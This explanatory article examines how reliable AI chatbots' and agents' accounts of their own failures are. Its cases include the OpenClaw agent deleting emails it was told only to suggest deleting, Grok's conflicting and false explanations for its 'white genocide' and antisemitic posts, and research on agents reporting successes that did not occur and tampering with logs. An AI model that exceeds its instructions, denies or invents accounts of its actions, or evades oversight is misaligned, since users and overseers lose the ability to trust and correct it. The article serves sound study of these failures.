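# What chatbots and AI agents said about their own failures, and what was later found

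## What a chatbot can know about its own failure, and how its account is checked

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and change files or data. When one of these systems posts something shocking or deletes someone's work, people tend to ask it why, and news outlets often report the answer as an admission. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, questioned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had just deleted or archived hundreds of her emails. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. When she asked whether it remembered that instruction, the agent answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec,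 deletes emails without permission*. It also apologized and promised that this would not happen again.

Yue gave a cause that the agent's answer left out. She wrote in a post that her inbox was so big that OpenClaw had summarized the earlier conversation to save space, a step developers call compaction, and "it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If she is right, the agent was working from text that didn't include the rule when it deleted the emails. Her question then restated the rule, so the agent could have written "I remember" from the question alone.

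A self-account is what an AI system says, during or after an incident, about what it did and why. Its value depends on what information the system had when it gave the account.

### What the answer can draw on

A chatbot's main source of information about its own failure is the context window, the text a model can read when it answers: instructions, the conversation so far, and any tool results. The window has a size limit, which is why OpenClaw compacts long conversations. It may or may not include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that reasoning normally stays in the history so that Claude can see why it made each edit. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a faulty update on March 26, 2026 made the software delete older reasoning on every turn once a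 session had been idle for more than an hour. The fault lasted until April 10. If a user in such a session had asked why Claude changed a file earlier, Claude could have seen the change but not the reasoning behind it.

Part of the context window is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message and the user usually never sees. A model can often repeat its system prompt accurately, but that doesn't mean it can tell how the instructions affect its behaviour. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped the length of replies, after weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Claude could read the line the whole time, but staff measured its effect by later removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

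For agents, the most important evidence is tool results, such as the error message after a failed command, the list of files left in a folder, or the number of rows that changed in a database. These are direct evidence of what the agent did, but they are incomplete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that an agent may not see every error in a terminal or every log its code produces. An agent can also report a result for a check it never ran.

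Some chatbots also search the web or social media, including for facts about themselves. In 2025 xAI, the company behind Grok, explained that Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about itself (quoted in Willison, 2025). During a scandal, many of the results of such a search are other people's guesses, and a reporter who then quotes the chatbot presents those guesses as its own account of what happened.

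A model can also draw on its training data, the text it learned from. Developers collect this text before release, so it almost never covers the incident in question. But it contains many apologies, accounts of database disasters and descriptions of older AI systems, and from these the model can assemble a reason that would fit some failure, though not necessarily its own.

A chatbot normally has no access to other facts about its failure. Server logs are stored on the company's machines. Separate software or staff make moderation decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account, and the chat may not contain any trace of these decisions or of anything else employees do. The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 were caused by three changes, each made on its own schedule and affecting different users. Anthropic's engineers could read the code, and they still needed over a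 week to find the cause of the reasoning bug alone. The computation behind an earlier output is even harder for a chatbot to know, because the transcript records only the words, not the vast number of arithmetic steps that produced each one.

The reliability of an account therefore depends a good deal on where someone asks for it. A same-conversation account comes while the record of the incident is still in the text the model can read, so an agent can copy the command it ran from a few lines above. A fresh account comes from a new conversation, where the model shares a name and perhaps its training with the system that failed, but has no evidence about the failure unless someone supplies a record or the system looks one up. Even in the original conversation, compaction may already have removed the line that matters, as Yue believes it did.

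### The argument against asking, and the reply

In August 2025 Benj Edwards of Ars Technica argued, in *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes*, that people who question a chatbot wrongly picture a single person who was there and can look back. Edwards described a chatbot as a program that generates plausible text from its training, its prompt and any search results. It cannot inspect the system around it, which may include other models and moderation software. The wording of a question also affects the answer, so a frightened user who asks whether everything is gone is more likely to be told yes. Edwards cited two recent cases in which Replit's coding agent had wrongly told its user that a rollback (restoring a system to an earlier saved state) was impossible, and Grok had given conflicting reasons for its own suspension from X. Adi Robertson made much the same case in The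 Verge that month, and argued that the companies that build chatbots are responsible for explaining what went wrong.

Both writers warn about confabulation, a fluent, false explanation given without any intent to deceive. People do it too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological research going back to 1977 in which people made up reasons for their own behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment on language models in which the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was listed first. The models followed the pattern, but when asked to explain their answers, they generally gave some other justification and didn't mention the pattern.

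Researchers still disagree about whether a model can look inward at all. In some experiments, they shift a model's internal numbers towards a concept while it is running, then ask it whether anyone has interfered. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Claude models detected the interference some of the time. Singh and colleagues added a control that pushed the model towards the concept using only the wording of the prompt. Four openly available models often reported interference in that case too, even when explicitly told to distinguish between the two. Their reports seem to reflect a general sensitivity to something odd, which is much less than self-inspection.

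*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It tested how well an outside predictor could forecast a model's behaviour with the help of an explanation. The model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, including stronger ones, that had seen only its inputs and outputs. This was true even for Google's Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning that could have given their explanations an advantage. However, better prediction across many cases does not establish that a model's account of a particular failure is true, and the survey describes the field's results as mixed.

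A model with the transcript in its context window can answer many questions about an incident without introspection, such as which file went missing, which command ran, and whether the user had said stop. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to follow its answer with a report that was rewarded only for honesty. On tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to report it in 4.4% of cases on average. Most of these misses came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed a mistake. In one case that it did report, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model printed "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, then admitted in its report that it had not met the counts.

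In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can admit cheating more easily than it can invent a lie that survives a check, since it can simply show how it cheated. They say a model still in the same conversation can draw on the internal state behind its earlier answer as well as its text, but they had not yet measured how much this helps. They also acknowledge that a model may answer people's questions honestly and leave out what nobody thought to ask.

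Those results come from the company that gave the model its special training. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six models without that training. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run, and scored 3,600 replies by hand. Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% of replies claimed a success that had not occurred. An instruction to disclose failures reduced this to 9.3%, and a fixed form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0.8%. In the first three models, 85% of replies to prompts that forced a choice made false claims, compared with almost none of the replies to neutral prompts. The tasks also differed between kinds of prompt, so wording alone may not explain the gap, but the pattern fits what Edwards wrote about leading questions.

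The advice not to ask is therefore too broad. It holds for fresh accounts and for most statements about motives or company decisions, but an agent's answer about events still in the transcript is a useful lead. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises engineers to read the raw transcript as well, because what agents omit can matter more than what they include.

### Taking an account apart

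A chatbot's account of its own failure usually mixes statements about what happened, why it happened, what people can still repair, and who decided something, so checking starts with separating them. Each statement is then marked confirmed if later evidence supports it, contradicted if later evidence conflicts with it, or unverified if no available evidence settles it. An unverified statement may still be true, since the reason a chatbot gives can be plausible, even likely, and never be verified.

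In an invented example, an agent that manages an online shop writes: "I overwrote 312 prices in the production database because I misread the discount file. A rollback is impossible. The company's safety team has suspended my access." (A production database holds the live data an application depends on, rather than a copy for development.) These three sentences contain four statements.

| Statement | Kind | Later evidence | Verdict |
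|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overwrote 312 prices | What happened | The database log shows 312 changed prices | Confirmed |
| It misread the discount file | Why | Nobody kept the chain of thought or ran the agent again | Unverified |
| A rollback is impossible | What can be repaired | The shop's owner restores the previous night's backup | Contradicted |
| The safety team suspended its access | Who decided | The access log shows an automatic limit and no action by staff | Contradicted |

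A news story about this account would probably lead with the misread file, the one statement with no evidence either way.

A chatbot's statements about why it failed are the hardest to check, because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, as *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper uses resampling, which means running a model again from a point in a recorded transcript, often with edits, to see what it does. If misleading parameter names caused a coding error, for example, renaming the parameters should prevent it. For each odd behaviour, an investigating agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments, with 30 responses to each edited prompt. Karvonen and colleagues took only the measured changes as fact and treated the written explanations, however compelling, as possibly wrong. They also found that predictors with tools for reading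 a model's internal state did no better than one that only read the transcript. For the invented shop, someone would rewrite the discount file more clearly and see whether the agent still spoiled the prices.

Later evidence also varies in quality. Logs and tests are the best evidence because they record or reproduce the event. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would want, including every input and output with its time, the reasoning, the exact model version, and the state of each tool before and after. These records can be deleted after a set period. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. A user's own transcript or screenshots also count as logs to the extent that they are complete.

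An independent investigation ranks second because it depends on records the developer provides. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined a July 2026 hack by OpenAI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had chosen the period the investigation covered and that the agents had tried to tamper with logs.

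The company's statement ranks below that. It may be a postmortem, a developer's or operator's public account of what caused an incident. The company is often the only party with access to the facts, so its statement is necessary but hard to check. The company also has a product to sell, may face a lawsuit, and chooses what to release. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. They use as a case study EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. The public advisories describe what happened but omit the details that would pinpoint why the agent complied. A statement against the company's own interest deserves more trust. One example is Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults, in which the company blames its own decisions and lists the reviews that missed the bug, though this account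 also relies on records that outsiders cannot see.

Press reports come last because most of them repeat one of the other sources, and five articles may rest on a single post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, a public record of the OpenClaw case, cites Yue for the lost instruction, and The Daily Star relied on the same posts. Her screenshots show the agent running delete commands while she tells it to stop, so the agent's statement "I violated it" counts as confirmed. Yue is the only source for the compaction that would explain the violation.

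## Grok on its "white genocide" replies, May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X, Elon Musk's social network, with paragraphs about "white genocide" in South Africa. Grok has an account there that replies when someone tags it in a post. When one user asked how many times the streaming service HBO had changed its name, Grok gave the number and then began discussing attacks on white farmers. It did the same when a user asked for a post by Pope Leo XIV to be explained in "Fortnite terms", according to Nolan and Smith (2025), *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*. CNN's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot brought up 'white genocide' in unrelated queries* describes another reply that changed the subject but kept speaking in a pirate accent.

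The South African version of this conspiracy theory holds that attacks on white farmers amount to racial extermination. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) noted that a South African court had rejected the claim in February. The subject was already in the news. Two days before Grok's replies, the Trump administration had welcomed a group of white South Africans as refugees, and Musk, who grew up in the country, had been promoting the claim for months.

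Most of the replies did not endorse the "white genocide" claim. Grok typically called it debated, contrasted the views of AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group, with court rulings, and mentioned "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got the same material. In an interview carried by Newsday (2025), Golbeck said that chatbot answers normally vary but these kept making nearly identical points, so someone had probably "hard-coded" them. By late afternoon many of the replies had disappeared from X.

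### The reasons Grok gave

Grok gave some explanations without being asked. In a May 14 reply quoted in Fast Company's *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot faces backlash over white genocide claims* (2025), Grok wrote, "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real", and said the same instruction told it to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. In another conversation, Grok added that the instruction conflicted with its design, which was to give truthful answers based on evidence, according to Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*.

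Grok gave other people the opposite answer. In a thread CNN found, a user asked Grok to elaborate on how it was instructed. Grok replied that it "was not instructed to accept white genocide in South Africa as fact" and attributed its earlier statement to "specific user-provided facts". Those posts later disappeared too. When CNN asked the question itself, Grok blamed a "failure to pivot away from the incorrect topic" after bringing it up.

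CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports two conflicting answers from Grok. On Wednesday, CNBC asked, "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?", and got similar answers through several X accounts. Grok said it "appears I was instructed to address the topic", suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data", and named Musk's influence as the likely source. By Thursday morning, Grok was answering, "No, I wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies".

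Grok's most widely reported answer was to Fortune, which published it on Thursday, May 15. "The issue stems from an instruction I received from my creators at xAI," Grok wrote. It said it had been "explicitly directed" to accept the genocide narrative as real, and that this had overridden its usual focus on relevance. It apologized and said the problem was over and many of the replies were gone.

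Grok gave another explanation in an answer that appears in Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025). It said that a fine-tuning update (extra training on a smaller set of examples) had given too much weight to the topic's "embeddings", the lists of numbers that represent words and ideas inside a model, and that high engagement on X had made the problem worse. This is the most technical of the explanations, and it conflicts with what the company said that night.

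### What xAI confirmed

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it posted that at about 3:15 AM PST on May 14 "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt on X". The change, it wrote, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's internal policies and core values. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* reproduces the passage. Whoever made the edit had got around the company's code review, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* explains. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock.

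In its own statement, xAI made the embarrassing admission that someone could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without anyone checking. But xAI also shifted the blame from itself to a person it did not name by calling the change "unauthorized".

Outside evidence supports the central point, that Grok had been given an instruction. Before xAI said anything, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, argued in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* that someone had put extra text in front of users' questions. He said a subtler change to the model itself would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but allowed for botched fine-tuning or a deliberate adjustment inside the model, like the one Anthropic made in 2024 to a version of Claude that constantly brought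 up the Golden Gate Bridge. David Harris, who lectures on AI ethics at UC Berkeley, told CNN it was also possible that outsiders had flooded the system with posts to skew it. xAI's statement fits Guzdial's reasoning and the behaviour people saw, so the existence of an instruction counts as confirmed.

| Date (2025) | Who asked | Cause Grok gave | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14 | Nobody | An instruction to accept "white genocide" as real | Instruction on the topic confirmed; its wording unverified |
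| May 14 | A user on X | No such instruction; "user-provided facts" | Contradicted |
| May 14 or 15 | CNN | Failure to leave a topic it had raised | Contradicted as the root cause |
| May 14 | CNBC | Apparently an instruction, probably due to Musk's influence | Instruction confirmed; Musk's role unverified |
| May 15 | CNBC | Not programmed to promote the idea | Contradicted as an account of May 14 |
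| May 15 | Nolan and Smith for Fortune | An instruction from its creators at xAI | Instruction confirmed; who ordered it unverified |
| May 15 | Mediaite | A fine-tuning update that over-weighted the topic | Contradicted |

In its second answer to CNBC, Grok said "I wasn't programmed". If xAI had already restored the old prompt by Thursday morning, that may have accurately described Grok's instructions at the time. But a reader would take it as an answer about the day before, and it was wrong about that day. Grok also denied only that it had been told to promote or endorse the idea, and nobody outside xAI can tell how far the instruction went in that direction without the text of the edit.

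"My creators at xAI" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean one person with access to the prompt, or that the company decided to do this. In its statement, xAI denied the second and suggested the first by describing a breach of its own review process, but it gave no name or motive. Newsday wrote that an employee had made the change, while Gizmodo noted that xAI had avoided saying so and suspected Musk.

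The case against Musk is circumstantial. On May 13 he shared a video of white crosses along a South African road. Another user had commented on it that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether that was true, and it answered that the monument commemorates farmers of any race. The off-topic replies began the next day. Gizmodo also pointed out that 3:15 AM on the US west coast was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land. It conceded that it had no proof, and that staff might have wanted to tilt Grok in Musk's favor without being told to. When Grok named Musk to CNBC, it gave his public statements as the reason. The journalists were making the same inference, so Grok's answer is not additional evidence.

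### How Grok could have got it partly right

A chatbot can report its own instructions correctly without introspection, because the system prompt is part of its input for every reply. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that an edit to the prompt takes effect at once, whereas retraining does not. An edit at 3:15 a.m. could therefore have shaped Grok's replies that same day, and Grok could have quoted it in them. Fine-tuning would have given Grok no new instruction to quote, because it changes a model's weights rather than its prompt.

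Many developers tell their models to keep the system prompt secret, but these instructions often fail. xAI said it did not protect its prompts. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code extract the hidden prompt of one of its own helper agents. The result differed in wording from the text in Claude Code's files but closely matched its meaning.

So Grok may have read the instruction. The best evidence is its unprompted remark, which no leading question could have suggested. The remark named the right topic and came on the right day, and other users saw much the same wording. But Grok also denied having any such instruction in at least one thread that day. The denial would be less puzzling if xAI had already removed the line, but the company said only when the prompt was edited, not when it was fixed.

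Grok may instead have repeated what it found on X. It can search posts there, and its Wednesday answer to CNBC cited several users and news outlets that had reported the strange replies. If Grok could read the instruction directly, it probably wouldn't have needed press coverage to conclude that it "appears" to have one. CNBC got the answer from several accounts, but this adds little evidence that Grok was reading its instructions, because it could have drawn on the same posts each time.

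Grok's answer to Fortune looks even more second-hand. It included details that a system prompt would not normally contain, namely that the problem was fixed and that many of the replies had been removed. The off-topic replies had stopped on Wednesday, so the instruction had probably been removed before Fortune asked. Grok's phrase about accepting "the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" also matches, word for word, a text already going around on X.

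The remaining possibility is that Grok was guessing, which best explains its wrong answers. Over two days it blamed an instruction, facts from users, a habit of getting stuck on a topic, and a fine-tuning fault. With that many guesses, one was fairly likely to be close to the truth. CNBC's question also encouraged a yes, and an instruction is an obvious thing to suspect when a chatbot suddenly repeats its owner's political concerns.

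Each of these explanations could be true of a different answer. Most likely, Grok read the instruction when it mentioned that instruction unasked on May 14, had picked up the story from posts and news reports by the time it answered Fortune, and made up the fine-tuning fault it described to Mediaite.

### The prompt Grok showed Tufekci

The text going around on X came from Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist. She tried to get the instruction from Grok, which produced what it called its "verbatim" system prompt. The crucial lines, which Landymore quotes, told Grok to accept the genocide narrative as real, to acknowledge complexity, and to make sure the perspective came through "even if the query is unrelated". Grok said the prompt dated from that Wednesday.

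Tufekci warned that Grok might have invented the text. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* repeated the warning but said xAI had essentially confirmed the leading theory about a changed prompt.

The text matches Grok's replies so closely that Grok may have worked backwards from them to produce it. It contains instructions to acknowledge complexity and to raise the subject even where it was irrelevant, and Grok kept calling the claim complex and bringing it up under baseball posts. It is hard to see why anyone trying to shift opinion would give the second instruction, since off-topic replies were bound to expose the attempt. But people do write clumsy instructions, and whoever made this edit skipped the review that might have caught one. The date in the text is a weaker reason for doubt, because a prompt can contain today's date but would not usually record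 when it was last changed.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought Grok had pieced together the quoted instructions from the available evidence, and that they were not real but were close to what had "basically happened". He had noticed that Grok mentioned a "Post Analysis" in several replies, and he theorized that a second, hidden program with access to web and X search received the instructions and passed its notes to Grok. Grok's own system prompt would then have contained nothing unusual, but the slanted notes would still have been in its context window. xAI's statement that someone had changed the response bot's prompt is evidence against this theory, but it is not decisive because the company has never shown the altered text.

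The wording Tufekci obtained can't be verified from the public record either. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that xAI did not disclose how the model had been changed or who changed it. A complete, timestamped archive of the replies could show whether Grok mentioned an instruction before any user on X had suggested one. But X deleted many of the replies, and one of the first users to get an admission from Grok appears to have lost their account.

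### The February precedent

A better example of Grok's instructions coming to light is from February 2025, when X users pointed out a line in its system prompt instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change on X. He said that an employee had made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the company reversed it as soon as people complained (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In a separate post he described the employee as someone from OpenAI who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved.

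Willison also records Babuschkin saying at the time that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do. xAI had not yet started publishing the prompts on GitHub, so users were presumably getting them from Grok.

In February, users found a specific line while it was still in force, and co-founder Babuschkin answered complaints about it. In May, xAI confirmed that there had been an instruction but described it in only a dozen vague words. Babuschkin had said in February that an employee made the change and explained why, but the public had only the company's word for this. The line did not identify its author, so even a perfect recitation by Grok would not have shown whether an engineer, a manager or Musk had typed it.

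After the February incident, many articles described someone at xAI quietly adding a political instruction to Grok's prompt. Anyone trying to explain the events of May, including Grok, could draw on that story.

### What the published prompts can show

xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub the day after the incident. One of the lines Newsday found there reads, "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The prompts appeared after the repair, so they cannot show what Grok had been told on the morning of May 14. Their absence of any line about South Africa is no evidence that Tufekci's text was fake.

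The published prompts are more useful for later episodes. GitHub keeps old versions, so anyone can see which lines xAI added or deleted and when. Neumann and colleagues used that history to trace edits made to the X bot's instructions on three dates in one week of July 2025. The prompts were still public in August 2026 on xAI's GitHub page, by then under the name SpaceXAI.

However, the prompts xAI publishes on GitHub may be incomplete. Willison noticed in July 2025 that a line xAI blamed for another failure had never appeared in the public history, and that staff were updating the files by hand. A matching line on GitHub is therefore good support for what Grok says about its instructions, but the absence of one is only weak evidence against it.

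Some changes to a chatbot don't appear in its prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some other control. When someone asked for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, wanted companies to disclose both a model's system prompt and the manual changes they make after its main training.

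### The Holocaust death toll

On May 15, the day after the South Africa replies, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. It attributed the number to "mainstream" sources and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons.

The next day a user asked Grok why, and it answered that its skepticism "was due to an unauthorized change to my programming on May 14, 2025", which had made it question mainstream narratives, and that the fault was corrected by May 15. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reports the exchange. In another post Grok called the episode a "programming error, not intentional denial" and said xAI had blamed a rogue employee. The Guardian's *Musk's AI bot Grok blames its Holocaust scepticism on programming error* (2025) noted that this post still misleadingly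 suggested that academics were debating the figure. Futurism found a third reply, in which Grok said its original answer had been "nuanced, not skeptical" and needed no excuse.

xAI's statement was public by then, and Grok repeated its date and key word, which made Grok's explanation sound official. But xAI had described an instruction to give a specific response on one political topic. It had not mentioned the Holocaust or mainstream narratives in general.

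The Holocaust answer may still be linked to the South Africa instruction. The prompt that Grok had shown Tufekci reportedly also told it to be skeptical of mainstream narratives, and The Decoder suggested that the Holocaust answer might have been an unintended side effect. But nobody has verified that prompt. Also, if xAI removed the instruction when the South Africa replies stopped on Wednesday, it was no longer there when Grok gave the Holocaust answer on Thursday.

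The approved prompt may also explain the answer. In its published instructions, xAI told Grok to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority, and Grok's answer treated a well-documented death toll as a mainstream claim to be doubted. If that line caused the answer, xAI's normal instructions were at fault and no rogue edit was needed. Testing this would require asking the same model the original question many times, with and without that line.

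xAI had not said by May 19 whether the Holocaust answer had anything to do with the unauthorized change, and no later confirmation from the company is known. Grok's explanation for it remains unverified.

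## Grok on its antisemitic posts and its suspension, July and August 2025

On July 4, 2025, seven weeks after the South Africa replies, Musk posted that his company had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. On July 8, Grok began attacking Jews on X. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes one widely viewed thread. Grok claimed to recognize a woman in a screenshot and linked her to an account with the surname Steinberg. It accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods and added, "that surname? Every damn time". When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game Wolfenstein.

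The same day, users got Grok to write violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and political analyst who often argues with racists on X. Grok also explained step by step how to pick the lock on his front door, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). A gunman had killed a Minnesota lawmaker at her home less than a month before. Stancil counted hundreds of these Grok posts by the end of the day and took screenshots before the company deleted the worst of them.

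Grok writes nearly all the posts on the @grok account, but xAI's staff occasionally post announcements there, and the two are easy to confuse. At about 7 p.m. Eastern time on July 8, the account posted that "we" were working to remove "the inappropriate posts" and that xAI had acted to ban hate speech. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) attributes this post to Grok. Staff probably wrote it, because according to xAI's later timeline, the company had switched the bot off about 45 minutes earlier.

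### Grok's reasons and denials

While the posts were still going up, Stancil asked Grok why it would now write rape fantasies for racist accounts when two days earlier it "wouldn't dare". Grok answered that "Elon's recent tweaks dialed back the woke filters" and that it could now take on hypotheticals "without the PC handcuffs". CNN's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot is suddenly posting antisemitic tropes* quotes a reply to another user in which Grok gave much the same reason but began with "Nothing happened".

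Grok was partly right. On July 6, xAI added lines to Grok's public system prompt telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Tests by the New York Times suggest that such edits shifted Grok's political answers. Grok had earlier said that right-wing political violence was more frequent and deadly. After the July 6 change, it told the Times that the left was associated with more violent incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers further right on more than half of the Times's test questions. These tests measured political slant, not how readily Grok would praise Hitler or threaten someone.

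Grok could have got this explanation from its own prompt, which contained the July 6 lines, or from X, where Musk had advertised the update. Nobody has shown that Grok had anything that could be called a "woke filter" or that Musk personally ordered the change.

When people asked about particular posts, Grok often said it had been joking. Fox 7 Austin's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok makes antisemitic posts on X* reports that it called the MechaHitler name "pure satire" in one answer and a "sarcastic jab" in another. It told users that the surname remark was "a cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme", and then, CBS News found, repeated the slur as a fact about people named Steinberg. No record could show whether joking was the reason for the posts. But Grok also defended them that day with lines like "truth ain't always comfy", which seems inconsistent with calling them satire.

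Grok did correct one mistake accurately. After users pointed out that the Steinberg account had disappeared, it said that it had responded too soon and that the account looked like a hoax by Groypers, a loose network of white nationalists. The account did belong to a troll, whose identity is unknown, and NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok as early as 2021, four years before the floods. Users had supplied the evidence in their replies, so Grok did not have to find it.

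Around 6 p.m. Eastern, Grok condemned Nazism and described its earlier posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". But no newer model had taken over, since Grok 4 came out the next day. According to xAI's timeline, the faulty bot was either still running or had been off for a few minutes.

On Wednesday, July 9, Grok said that it "never made comments praising Hitler" and "never will", according to CNBC's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot denies that it praised Hitler* (2025). It also told CNBC that it had no direct access to its post history and could not "confirm or deny" a particular statement. If that was true, it had no grounds for its denial.

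CNN asked Grok about the Stancil posts the same day, and Grok replied, "I didn't threaten to rape Will Stancil or anyone else." Morrow and Eadicicco report in *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* that Grok later acknowledged "those responses" as part of a broader problem that had led X to suspend Grok's text replies. Grok then added, "I am a different iteration, designed to avoid those kinds of failures."

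CNN and CNBC probably questioned Grok in its private chat. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports that xAI froze the public account on Tuesday evening but left the private chat running. If the newsrooms used the private chat, Grok answered them in new conversations that held no record of the posts. Grok told CNBC that it was designed to be respectful and avoid hateful content, and it seems to have inferred its past behavior from that design. It probably found out from a search of the web or X that X had suspended its text replies.

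The phrase "a different iteration" was partly accurate. In *No Grok No*, written that week, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the private Grok gave very different answers from the public one and reportedly had not behaved in the same extreme way. But most readers would take the phrase to mean that a safer model had replaced the one that made the threats, and Grok 4 would not be released for some hours.

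The denials were easy to disprove because Stancil had screenshots, reporters had copied the Hitler post, and xAI apologized for all of it a few days later. Mowshowitz cautions that messages to Grok can carry invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything that prompted a reply. This makes it harder to tell why Grok wrote a post, but it doesn't support Grok's denials that it wrote them.

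Stancil told the Star Tribune that during the attack, too, Grok would deny writing things it had just posted. The bot was contradicting text it could read if those posts were in the same thread, but it may not have had access to posts in other threads.

| Date (2025) | Subject of the question | Grok's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Stancil: what had changed in two days | Musk's "tweaks" loosened "woke filters" | Looser instructions confirmed; Musk's role and the filters unverified |
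| July 8 | The name MechaHitler | "Pure satire" | Unverified |
| July 8 | The vanished Steinberg account | A hoax had fooled it | Fake account confirmed; who ran it unverified |
| July 8, evening | The earlier posts | An error by "an earlier model iteration" | Contradicted |
| July 9 | CNBC: praise for Hitler | It never made such comments | Contradicted |
| July 9 | CNN: the Stancil posts | It threatened nobody | Contradicted |

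### The update xAI blamed

On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This explanation put much of the blame on users.

xAI's account followed late on Friday, July 11, in a series of posts on the Grok account. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) judged them to be an official statement and not the chatbot's own text. The company traced the failure to an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" and said this was independent of the underlying language model. In other words, xAI had changed the software that prepares Grok's input, and the model itself was the same as before.

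A web page titled *groks instructies* (Dutch for "Grok's instructions") preserves the whole statement. The update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7. It unexpectedly added a set of old instructions that were supposed to be out of use to what Grok received with each request. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and began to investigate. They disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 PM, some 16 hours after the update.

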